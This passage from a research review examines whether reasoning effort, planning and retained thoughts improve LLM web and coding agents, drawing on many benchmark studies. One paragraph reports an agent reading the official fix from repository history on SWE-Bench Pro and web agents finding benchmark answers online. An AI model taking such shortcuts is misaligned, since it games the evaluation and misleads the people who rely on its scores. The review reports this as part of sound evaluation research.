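which is one in four for a task that the agent solves half the time. If 26 of the 89 tasks were coin tosses like this, and the outcome of the rest were certain, two runs at the *same* setting would disagree on 13 tasks on average. GPT-5.6-sol's two runs disagreed on 13. A split at least as uneven as eight against five would happen more than half the time by luck.

Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with four runs per task at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower setting and all four failed at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when it went from high to extra-high effort.

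This test is much less strict than it sounds. If an agent solves a task 16% of the time, at least one of four runs will succeed about half the time, so the task has a one-in-four chance of appearing lost even if nothing has changed. Compared with a single run, four runs make these false losses rarer for tasks the agent usually solves but more common for tasks it rarely solves. The researchers say the losses occur "at rates comparable to chance", so their results don't establish that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

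The DeepSWE runs show a clear average benefit from higher reasoning effort. When GPT-5.6-sol had up to two attempts per task, it succeeded on 59.6% of tasks at low effort and 79.9% at extra-high effort. Starting at low effort and retrying at extra-high after a failure succeeded on 76.8%, at a much lower cost than two extra-high attempts. That approach requires a reliable way to detect the first failure, which a web agent often won't have. A failed attempt on a website may also have placed an order or changed a setting, so the second attempt wouldn't start from the same state.

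Higher effort can also raise scores by making an agent more likely to find the answer than work it out. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, the history of each code repository sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, where its success rate was 15.9 points higher. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both settings. Some other models kept much of their gain from higher effort. Web agents can cheat in a similar way. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench where an agent came across the benchmark's answers online.

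### Where higher effort pays

The results on WorkArena L1 and Online-Mind2Web differ too much for sampling error or grading errors to explain. A grader that is wrong on 15% of runs, equally often in each direction, shrinks the measured gap between two settings by 30%, so a true gain of 17 points would still show up as about 12.

The Claude agents on live sites may already have been thinking in the "no reasoning" runs. In a log from Browser Use, the agent writes an assessment of its last step, a memory note and its next goal before each action. For these agents, switching on the reasoning setting added hidden reasoning to a written plan. This could explain the small gains in Browser Use, though not necessarily those in SeeAct. The o4-mini runs have a similar limitation, because the model reasons even at low effort.

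Budget size is a less convincing explanation. Claude's 4,096-token limit was a quarter of Gemini's higher limit on WorkArena, but Claude Opus 5 normally used about a tenth of a budget that size in the robotics experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 may have behaved differently, and nobody has reported how many thinking tokens they used per turn on Online-Mind2Web.

The gain from extra thinking can depend on how much of the task the agent can see. In the main WorkArena experiment, agents received the current page but no earlier ones. When Enomoto and colleagues added the four previous pages, Gemini's score rose from 28.5% to 39.4% at the small budget, but only from 45.5% to 48.2% at the large one. Its gain from extra thinking shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8, so a better record of the task could provide about half the benefit that thinking had. The same change barely helped gpt-oss-20b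 at low or high effort, and its gain from thinking remained above 22 points.

Thinking also seems to help when the agent has to work out where to go next from information it already has. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed thinking to choose among 100 websites but not to use a single index. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests agents that call software tools instead of using a browser, reports a similar result. At higher reasoning effort, one agent completed all 20 of its episodes instead of 11, and 18 instead of 2 in a harder variant. The extra reasoning reduced the number of failed searches, but the agents still didn't find the most efficient route.

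Other failures have causes that reasoning can't remove. Kapoor and colleagues found that roughly 40% of failed runs on AssistantBench and two benchmarks outside the browser hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench agents also received conflicting instructions about what to return when they couldn't find an answer, so some lost credit for explaining that they had given up. WorkArena runs on one controlled platform, so more of its failures are likely to be the agent's own mistakes.

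These explanations are hard to separate because the two web experiments used different models, software and tasks. The best-supported one is that higher reasoning effort helps most when an agent has few other aids, such as written notes or a view of earlier pages, and when its prompt already contains the information it needs. The model must also be able to use that information, which gpt-oss-20b often failed to do with long HTML pages.

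## Does thinking help by breaking a goal into steps?

Thinking may help by turning a distant goal into nearer ones, as Wei and colleagues suggested. In the best-sellers task, no link on the catalogue page matches the goal of finding the top three products, but one does match the subgoal "open the reports section". If the agent writes down subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₖ, it can choose each action from π(a | x, gᵢ), and the right action should be more likely than when the prompt contains only the final goal.

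This hypothesis makes two predictions. A plan should help even if someone else wrote it, because the agent needs the subgoal and not the ability to work it out. Longer tasks should also benefit more. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability q and that one mistake ruins the task. A task with T steps then succeeds with probability q^T. If a plan raises q from 0.90 to 0.95, the results are:

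| Steps | Success without a plan | Success with a plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 5.1 |

The ratio keeps rising with task length, although the gain in percentage points eventually shrinks. But anything that makes single steps more reliable, such as a better record of what has happened on the page, produces the same pattern. Results from giving models a plan they didn't write are therefore more informative than results from longer tasks.

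### ReAct and the first action-only comparison

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the method of alternating thoughts and actions. They gave Google's PaLM model a worked example of a WebShop purchase, with the written thoughts either included or removed. The model succeeded on 40.0% of 500 shopping requests with thoughts and 30.1% without, a gap of more than three standard errors.

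When Yao and colleagues read the runs, they found that the thoughts helped the agent recognise which products and options fitted the request. They don't attribute this gain to planning. Newer models may not need written thoughts to match products to a request, since three of the four models in the LaRMA comparison did better on WebShop without them.

Their closest test of decomposition used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, rather than a browser. One agent could write any kind of thought, while another could only describe the current state and what it still had to do. With the best of six prompts for each, the unrestricted agent completed 71% of the games and the restricted one 53%. The restricted agent often misjudged when a subgoal was complete or which one came next. However, it also couldn't reason about where household objects are usually kept, so decomposition doesn't explain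 the whole 18-point gap.

### Plans from a separate model

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, split the web agent into two models. A planner writes the high-level steps, and an executor reads the plan and the page's HTML and chooses each action. Both are versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The success rates on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, in percent, were:

| Source of the plan | Untrained executor | Executor trained on 1,113 examples | Executor trained on 923 more runs as well |
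|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 9.9 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Untrained planner | 14.2 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Best trained planner, one fixed plan | 29.6 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Trained planner, new plan after every action | 44.2 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
| The same, with written reasoning before plans and actions | – | – | 57.6 |

The fixed plans from the best planner tripled the untrained executor's success rate, a gain of almost five standard errors. This is good evidence that giving an agent a plan can cause it to succeed. The same plans raised the trained executors' success rates by only 6 or 7 points, little more than one standard error.

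Plans from the untrained planner cut the success of the trained executors by 19 and 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues think the executors were following plans that didn't fit the websites. (The executors in the top row also had different training, without plans, so the rows differ in more than the plan.)

Training the planner took a lot of data specific to these sites. GPT-4o generated a plan from each successful run it was given and matched the run's actions to the plan's steps. It then generated 10,000 similar plans, and 5,000 more for the kinds of task the planner had got wrong.

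Replanning after every action produced another large gain, but it also gave the planner more information. A fixed plan for following a project's top contributor can only include a step to find out who that is. Once the agent has opened the list of contributors, the next plan can include the name. The plan then also serves as a record of the task, so some of the gain may come from better state tracking. The planner receives the current page each time too, so the first step in its new plan may be little more than a description of the next action.

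With written reasoning added, this system solved six more tasks, a difference well within sampling error. If plans and ordinary thoughts help in some of the same ways, we would expect a small gain.

### An agent that decides when to plan

*AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave a single agent two planning commands alongside clicking and typing. "Branch" adds a subgoal to a tree of plans, and "prune" abandons a plan and returns to an earlier one. On a 190-task sample of WebArena, adding the commands raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 36.8% to 44.2% (14 more tasks) and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 32.1% to 33.7% (three more tasks).

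It is hard to credit decomposition with GPT-4-Turbo's larger gain. GPT-4-Turbo used the two commands only 15 times in all 190 tasks, so almost every use would have had to turn a failure into a success. Gemini used them 102 times and gained much less. After the change, GPT-4-Turbo also went back to an earlier page 123 times, up from 24, which may have mattered more. GPT-4-Turbo's gain is also only about 1.5 standard errors.

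When the agents did use the commands, they mainly used them to give up on a failed approach. One agent, looking for the national park nearest to Boston, added a new plan only after its first search had failed. This is useful, but it is closer to recovering from an error than to breaking a goal into steps at the start.

Yang and colleagues also tested another kind of outside plan by adding strategies that people had written for WebArena. The success rate across all 812 tasks fell slightly, from 43.1% to 41.1%. It rose by 6 percentage points on the shopping site but fell by 10 on the forum. In one forum task, the agent kept leaving the right page because it was following a strategy of consulting the full alphabetical list.

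### WebCoT: planning, comparing and going back

Training can also teach an agent to write plans as part of its thoughts. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBCOT*, began with Llama-3.3-70B's own runs on live websites and kept those that the model judged successful. They then created three kinds of written reasoning:

- Reflection and look-ahead. The researchers looked for loops, where the agent returned to a page it had already seen, and cut out the steps in between. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the thoughts in the shortened run as plans. For each thought, it received the task, the history, the current page, the chosen action and the later steps of the run.
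- Branching. The agent proposed several actions at each step. GPT-4o predicted the next two steps for each one and scored it from 0 to 1, and the agent took the action with the highest score. The researchers condensed the options, predictions and scores into a single thought.
- Rollback. The researchers chose pages from successful runs and had the model try a different action on the live site. If that led to failure, they added a thought explaining the mistake, followed by the command to go back.

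They added the data in stages, and included the more elaborate runs only for tasks that the simpler methods had failed to solve. They tested the agents on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular live websites, on Mind2Web-Live, which covers other live sites, and on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Training data | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
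|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 5.7 | 25 |
| The model's own successful runs | 29.5 | 7.5 | 33 |
| Plus reflection and look-ahead | 31.8 | 17.0 | 49 |
| Plus branching | 34.4 | 15.1 | 52 |
| Plus rollback | 41.0 | 20.8 | 56 |

The full method beats training on the model's own runs by 11.5 points on WebVoyager, more than three standard errors. But look-ahead, the part closest to decomposition, added 2.3 points there and branching added 2.6, both less than one standard error. Rollback added 6.7 points. The Mind2Web-Live scores are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, which would mean that look-ahead added five solved tasks, rollback added three, and branching lost one. Look-ahead's largest gain was 16 points on SimpleQA, but that benchmark's short questions should need less planning than most web tasks.

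Each stage also added new runs, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the thoughts. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues trained on the same runs with the model's original thoughts. For look-ahead, the model trained on rewritten plans scored 31.8% on WebVoyager and the one trained on the original thoughts scored 31.4%, a difference of about one task. Nearly all of the small WebVoyager gain therefore came from the runs themselves. The model trained on plans also did better by three tasks on Mind2Web-Live and by two points on SimpleQA. Rewriting the thoughts mattered more once the data included branching. It raised the WebVoyager score from 28.0% to 34.4%, although the model solved three fewer Mind2Web-Live tasks. Hu and colleagues didn't run this comparison for rollback.

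It is also unclear whether rollback saves steps. The paper reports that runs were shorter with rollback, but by its formula, the average difference means they were slightly longer.

Adding look-ahead plans to every training run, instead of only those with loops, lowered WebVoyager success from 31.8% to 19.2%, below the untrained model's rate. The agents often invented things. One quoted a price for a 128 GB iPhone that wasn't on the page, and another tried to click element 11 when the highest number on the page was 5. A likely cause is that GPT-4o-mini had access to the later steps when it wrote the plans, so agents that imitate them learn to state what is on pages they haven't visited.

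### Decomposition only after a failure

In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary agent first attempts the whole task. If the agent reports failure, a planner divides the task into steps, usually three to five, and the agent attempts each one. The planner can divide a failed step again, up to a fixed depth.

With GPT-3.5 on 100 WebShop requests, the ordinary agent bought the right product 32% of the time and ADaPT did so 44% of the time. The ordinary agent scored 30% when allowed to retry, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. An agent that followed a fixed plan from the start scored 17%. Each method was run once, and ADaPT's lead over the ordinary agent is about 1.8 standard errors.

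Prasad and colleagues also tested harder tasks. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes, ADaPT raised success from 26.9% to 78.2% on recipes with two levels and from 1.8% to 38.7% on recipes with three. The gain in points is smaller on the deeper recipes but the ratio is far larger, as the simple model of task length predicts. On WebShop, they made the task harder by listing ten products per page instead of three. ADaPT's gain was about the same, at nine purchases out of 40 with ten products and eight with three. However, listing more products gives the agent more to compare without necessarily adding steps.

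A larger test of ADaPT comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, who used it as a baseline for RACE, their own method for skipping unnecessary thoughts. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop and three benchmarks outside the browser:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Ordinary agent | ADaPT | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 500 | 15.6% | 31.8% | +37% |
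| AppWorld (using apps through code interfaces) | 585 | 46.2% | 21.2% | +33% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in a text game) | 1,819 | 18.5% | 14.2% | +149% |
| DeepSearch (questions that need a search tool) | 400 | 29.3% | 25.8% | +40% |

The gain on WebShop and the loss on AppWorld are both far too large to be chance. They also contradict the simplest version of the hypothesis, under which breaking a goal into steps should help more on AppWorld, where a task can involve several apps, than on WebShop, where every purchase follows the same route.

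Cheng and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible reason is that AppWorld's steps are harder to separate than WebShop's. In the original ADaPT, a WebShop step needs little from earlier steps beyond the current page and the number of the chosen product. In AppWorld, an agent needs intermediate results from one app to decide what to do in another, and it may not receive them when it is working on a single step.

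Failed attempts may also do more harm in AppWorld than in WebShop, where an unsuccessful search changes nothing. AppWorld's checks test the final state of the apps, and if the first attempt changed some data before the agent gave up, the later steps would start from the wrong state. The 30-turn limit could add to the problem if the first attempt uses many turns.

ADaPT solved 146 fewer AppWorld tasks than the ordinary agent. It shouldn't normally lose tasks that agent can do, because it starts with the same agent and plans only after a reported failure. Either the agent often reported failure when it had succeeded, or ADaPT's version of the agent was worse even before it split any goals. GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake in the original WebShop test, overestimating its success by more than 30 points and so stopping too early. The AppWorld result is therefore evidence against using ADaPT there,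 but only weak evidence that splitting those goals is a bad idea.

### Is decomposition the cause?

A clear plan in a successful run is weak evidence of why the run succeeded. Much of the training data in Plan-and-Act and WebCoT consists of plans that a model wrote from runs that had already succeeded. These plans would look sensible even if the agent had found the right pages by chance.

The experiments that give the model a ready-made plan avoid this problem, and they show that a good plan can cause success. But a plan such as "open Reports, then Bestsellers, then set the dates" both breaks the goal into steps and reveals where the site keeps its sales rankings. Either could explain why GPT 5.5 completed the best-sellers task only when its prompt included the route.

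The untrained planner in Plan-and-Act could divide a goal into steps but had no training on the sites, so it comes closest to separating the two effects. Its plans gave the untrained executor a gain of about one standard error and made the trained executors much worse. That suggests knowledge of the site accounts for much of the benefit, although the planner may have been bad at dividing goals. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of giving one agent an ordered plan and another the same facts about the site as loose notes.

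## Does thinking help an agent keep track of a changing page?

Even a good plan can fail if the agent is wrong about the state of the page. Suppose an agent filters a shop's orders to show only the pending ones, opens the first, edits it and saves. Saving reloads the list and clears the filter. If the agent assumes the filter is still on and cancels the order at the top of the list, it may cancel one that has already shipped. A thought as short as "the list has grown, so the filter is off" could prevent that.

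The other explanation Wei and colleagues suggested for reasoning models' lead is that thinking helps an agent keep track of a changing page. An agent that writes down what has changed should act on the current state rather than an outdated one. Better decomposition wouldn't have prevented the mistake with the shipped order, because the subgoal of cancelling the next pending order was right.

### How pages change

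*AutoWebWorld* (2026), a method for generating artificial websites, includes a simple model of the problem. The state is a pair (p, σ), where p is the page and σ holds the page's variables, such as a filter, a sort order or the text in a search box. When an agent moves to a new page p′, the new variables are

σ′ = Init(p′) ⊕ Carry(σ)

Init gives the new page's default settings, Carry picks out the old settings that persist, and ⊕ merges the two. A filter stays on only if the site's code carries it over. The agent can't see that code, so it has to check the new page or remember how the site behaved last time.

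Live sites also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can have different results depending on the login, the session history and what other services have done in the meantime. WebArena treats the effect of an action as fixed, but *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) treats it as partly random.

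Most changes to a page are small. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) analysed Mind2Web's recordings of people using 137 websites, where the average page had 2,473 elements. In 78% of steps from one action to the next, the person stayed on the same page, and 52.9% of those same-page steps added or removed no elements. Only 2.5% of them changed more than 90% of the page. An agent could easily miss a small change on a page with thousands of elements. These figures don't count new values in existing elements, such as a ticked box, or changes made only in the site's database.

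### A test with hidden lock changes

The most detailed test of state tracking uses a small simulated file system, not a browser. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two of Alibaba's smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a task with three log files and a report. Each file is either locked or unlocked. The agent has eight turns, one command each, to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. The report must be locked at the end.

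The first observation lists whether each file is locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file, but not whether it is now locked. It can use a turn to check, or it can work out the answer from the last state it saw and the number of flips since then. An even number of flips leaves the lock as it was, and an odd number reverses it. All the observations and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent always has the information it needs.

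Both models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. The researchers also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. It kept either the commands alone, the commands and the short notes the model writes after its reasoning, or the commands, notes and full reasoning. This separates two possible benefits of thinking: extra computation before the current action and a written record for later ones.

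The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one. It counts only files that the agent hadn't already archived. With 500 episodes per condition for Qwen3-8B and 300 for Qwen3.5-9B, the results in percent were:

| Reasoning | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B violations | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3.5-9B violations | Qwen3.5-9B success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
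| Off | Commands | 22.8 | 44 | 15.2 | 35 |
| On | Commands | 1.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 53 |
| On | Commands and notes | 2.3 | 74 | 3.7 | 53 |
| On | Commands, notes and reasoning | 1.4 | 76 | 3.4 | 65 |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning cut violations by 20.9 points (22.8 − 1.9), and keeping it cut them by another 0.5 (1.9 − 1.4), which is small enough that it could be due to chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, generating reasoning cut violations by 10.4 points and keeping it cut them by 1.4. Because generating reasoning had the larger effect in both models, the paper's title credits computation and not memory.

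The success rates fit the paper's title less well than the violation rate does. Keeping old reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by about 12 points, two-thirds of the gain from generating reasoning. With the old reasoning kept, the model more often locked the report before finishing. Since web benchmarks score success, this result may matter more for web agents than the violation rate.

The 20.9-point gain is also weaker evidence of better change tracking than it seems. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last recorded value was "locked" and had not changed since. The agent had the file's current status in its prompt and moved the file anyway. It also checked locks about three times per episode, compared with one and a half for the reasoning agents. So most of these mistakes came from failing to apply a known fact, and only a few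 from missing a change.

Reasoning may also help larger models less. In further tests with Qwen3 models, reasoning cut violations at every size, but the reduction was smaller at 14 billion parameters (11.5 points) than at 8 billion (20.5 points). The models behind today's leading web agents are probably much larger than either.

### What happens when a note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested state tracking more directly. They took saved runs in which the agent had correctly noted whether a file was locked, and continued each run in two ways. In one, nothing happened to the file, so the note was still right. In the other, the latest observation included a notice that the file's lock had flipped, so the note was now wrong. They used 150 such cases per model. The flip locked the file in half of them and unlocked it in the rest.

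Without reasoning, keeping the notes in the prompt helped Qwen3-8B only when they were still correct. When the file was locked and stayed locked, the notes cut unsafe moves from 19 to 3 out of 75. When the file had just been locked but the note still said "unlocked", they raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31 out of 75.

Each case scored +1 if the agent's decision to move the file changed in the right direction after the flip, −1 if it changed in the wrong direction, and 0 if it stayed the same. With notes but no reasoning, the average was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B, so the agents almost ignored the announcement. With reasoning, the averages rose to 0.33 and 0.31, increases much too large to be due to chance.

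Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the file's status had also changed earlier in the run, and the model may have confused the two announcements. When the researchers numbered the announcements and described each as a separate event, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh set of runs. The numbering had no clear effect when the model didn't reason. A web agent's software could number page changes in the same way, but nobody has shown that this would help on websites.

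### Does it matter what the reasoning says?

Reasoning might help just because it gives the model more tokens to compute with, whatever they say. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text where the reasoning would go. They tried a string of dots as long as the model's own reasoning, reasoning from a different episode, and an accurate table of every file's lock and location. The results were:

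| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Rate | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 | 49% | 21 / 52 | 40% |
| Dots | 27 / 58 | 47% | 21 / 53 | 40% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 / 28 | 82% | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| Accurate state table | 32 / 101 | 32% | 20 / 128 | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 6% | 2 / 46 | 4% |

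The dots had no effect, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit. The state table result matters more for the state-tracking hypothesis, because if thinking helped only by working out the current state, a table with the correct state should help just as much. The table lowered the rate of violations per attempted move, but it made the agents attempt many more moves, so the number of violations hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B and rose for Qwen3-8B. The models often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

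The researchers then took pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With the reasoning from the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of them. When the researchers held the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision changed in at most two pairs. The agent based its decisions on the reasoning and largely ignored the history.

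The clearest evidence that reasoning can keep an agent up to date comes from another set of pairs, in which the file's lock had flipped once since the opening list, so the list was wrong. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B followed the old value. Across 122 pairs, it moved the file 17 times when it was now locked and 4 times when it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file 4 times and the unlocked file 37 times. Across 303 pairs, reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's moves of locked files from 98 to 7, but its moves of unlocked files barely changed, from 13 to 12. Reasoning seems to have made that model more cautious without making it better at using the new state.

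### Transplanted reasoning in a maze

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning can also override a fully visible state. The paper tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a text maze where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt shows the whole maze at every step, including the agent's position, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything.

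In one experiment, reasoning from one decision was inserted into the prompt for another, where the agent had chosen a different direction. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that went with the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen for the maze in the prompt. Inserting just the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

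A single sentence could have a similar effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a statement that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if its first choice had a probability below 0.7. It switched 62.5% of the time even when the first choice's probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

If web agents behave like this, an agent that mistakenly thinks "the filter is still on" could act on that thought even when the page shows no filter. Thinking would then help only as far as the thoughts are accurate, and a wrong thought could be worse than no thought. However, both experiments used small models and simple text environments, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

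The maze experiment also asked whether reasoning gives the model a sharper picture of its state. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the agent's position and progress from the model's internal activations. They also estimated how much the model valued each state, g(s), from the moves it made. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, the belief–action gap is

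R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where E averages over the states that the probes consider possible. R is zero if the agent picks the best action given that estimate of its state, and it grows as the choice gets worse.

After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, meaning the actions fitted the estimated state better. But the probes' estimates of the state became less certain, and their accuracy at identifying the agent's exact position in maze states they hadn't been trained on fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Like the state-table result, this suggests that reasoning helps the agent turn information into an action as well as find it.

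The measurements are rough. After reasoning, the probes read only the last three tokens before the action, and the model may store its position elsewhere. The estimated values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted those values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

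### Should an agent keep its old thoughts?

If most of the benefit comes from reasoning at the current turn, an agent could delete its old reasoning and make its prompt much shorter, since reasoning often takes up more of the prompt than the commands do. Mouseli and Moayedi's eight-turn results mostly support deleting old reasoning, but longer runs with the same model don't.

In runs of sixteen turns with seven flips, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when the agent reasoned but kept only its commands, and 1.7% when it also kept its old reasoning. Keeping just the short notes gave 4.8%, no better than keeping only the commands. Keeping the old reasoning therefore lowered the violation rate by about 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 in the eight-turn runs. Success rose from 66.7% to 74.7%.

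Much larger gains come from the Chinese company MiniMax (2025), which compared its M2 model with and without the thoughts from earlier turns. The table puts its figures next to the file-system ones, as success rates or benchmark scores in percent:

| Test | Model | Old thoughts removed | Old thoughts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B | 76 | 76 |
| File system, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 65 |
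| File system, 16 turns | Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | MiniMax-M2 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| xBench (search) | MiniMax-M2 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| GAIA (questions that need tools) | MiniMax-M2 | 67.9 | 75.7 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | MiniMax-M2 | 31.4 | 44.0 |
| Tau² (customer service) | MiniMax-M2 | 64 | 87 |

BrowseComp is the closest of these to web browsing, and its gain of 12.6 points is one of the largest. But MiniMax gives no error bars and doesn't describe how it ran the comparison. It published the figures to persuade developers to send old thoughts back to the model, after many had left them out by mistake. The company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the same kind of test without numbers and reports the largest gains in deep search and software engineering. In the earlier figures, however, the coding gain is the smallest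 of the five.

Training may account for part of the difference between the models. MiniMax trained M2 on runs that mix thoughts with actions, and designed it to receive all its earlier thoughts. Deleting them gives the model a kind of prompt that was rare or absent in its training, so its score could fall even if the thoughts contained nothing useful. Qwen3's standard software, by contrast, deletes old reasoning by default.

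In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark where a model calls software tools during a conversation. Keeping old thoughts, which the models drop by default, improved results by about 2–5%. This gain is modest compared with the 6–8% from presenting the history as separate messages instead of one block of text. Changing only the random seed could shift a multi-turn score by about 3%, so they averaged three runs.

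### When old thoughts are safe to delete

An agent should need its earlier reasoning less once the conclusions are recorded elsewhere. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on long computer tasks. At points where they could delete reasoning, they recorded whether the agent later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or made a new plan. It did so 67.3% of the time when a conclusion existed only in its reasoning, and 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, code or a tool's output.

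That comparison could mislead, because agents probably have more unrecorded conclusions early in a task, when they also have more work left. Within the same task, the difference was 19.8 points. Wang and colleagues then ran more controlled tests by deleting reasoning at a fixed point:

- Deleting all the reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. Keeping only the latest thought preserved the full 0.872.
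- After the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning made no difference, and the score stayed at 0.759.
- When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error again.

They also built a method that deletes old reasoning automatically. After each step, a separate model measures how predictable the words in each paragraph of reasoning are. Its measure is the average entropy per token,

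H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. The software deletes the 80% of paragraphs with the lowest entropy, on the theory that predictable text carries less information.

Deletion raised the average score over 260 tasks from 69.9 to 71.8. All the gain came from 60 security tasks, where the score rose by 22.9 points. On the other 200 tasks, it fell by an average of 4.4. The benchmark's web results are too unstable to use. Deletion lowered the web score by 2.2 points on the full set of 70 tasks, raised it by 19.5 on a subset of 20, and lowered it by 9.0 in a smaller comparison.

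Task length and where the agent's conclusions are stored explain many of the retention results. In the short file-system task, the prompt contained every event, so the model could work out the locks again on each turn. That is harder with sixteen turns and seven flips, so old reasoning becomes more useful. A coding agent's work is mostly in the files it has edited, which fits M2's small gain on SWE-bench Verified. On BrowseComp, the agent has to remember which candidates it has ruled out and why, and it may have written this down only in its thoughts. The 23-point gain on Tau² fits less well, because the customer's messages and the tool results stay in the prompt.

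For a web agent, the site stores much of the state. The agent can see whether a filter is on by looking at the current page, and an old thought about the filter may now be wrong. But no single page shows that the agent has compared three hotels and rejected the first two. If the agent's software removes earlier pages from the prompt, as in the main WorkArena experiment by Enomoto and colleagues, the agent's thoughts may be the only record of what those pages contained. Mouseli and Moayedi kept all old observations, and they note that retained reasoning may matter more when old observations are removed.

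An agent may eventually run out of context. When M2.7, a later version of the MiniMax model, was tested on BrowseComp, the software deleted all earlier replies and tool results whenever they filled more than 30% of the available context. M2.7 still scored 77.8%, so occasional large deletions don't rule out good results on long searches.

### Predicting how a page will change

An agent can also predict a change before acting, instead of recording it afterward. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models can make such predictions on WebArena. They gave four models a page and an action and asked which of two pages would come next. The wrong option was a similar-looking page from the same run. The models' average accuracy was 54.75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

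In a second test, the models had to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw what each action would lead to. Accurately predicting the result of each action would therefore help, but these 2024 models couldn't do so unaided.

Chae and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict page changes from about 14,000 recorded steps on WebArena's sites. Their agent proposes several actions, and the small model describes what each would change. Another model, V, estimates how much closer the result would bring the agent to its goal. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate:

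â = argmax over a of V(I, o, a, õ(a))

Here I is the user's instruction, o is the current page and õ(a) is the predicted change. With a limit of five actions per task, using these predictions raised GPT-4o's success on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. Both gains are a little over two standard errors, so prediction probably helped.

A smaller test on 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini shows what kind of prediction was useful:

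| Prediction for each action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| By GPT-4o-mini, without training | 17.5% |
| By the trained model, as a whole new page | 14.5% |
| By the trained model, as a description of what changes | 22.0% |

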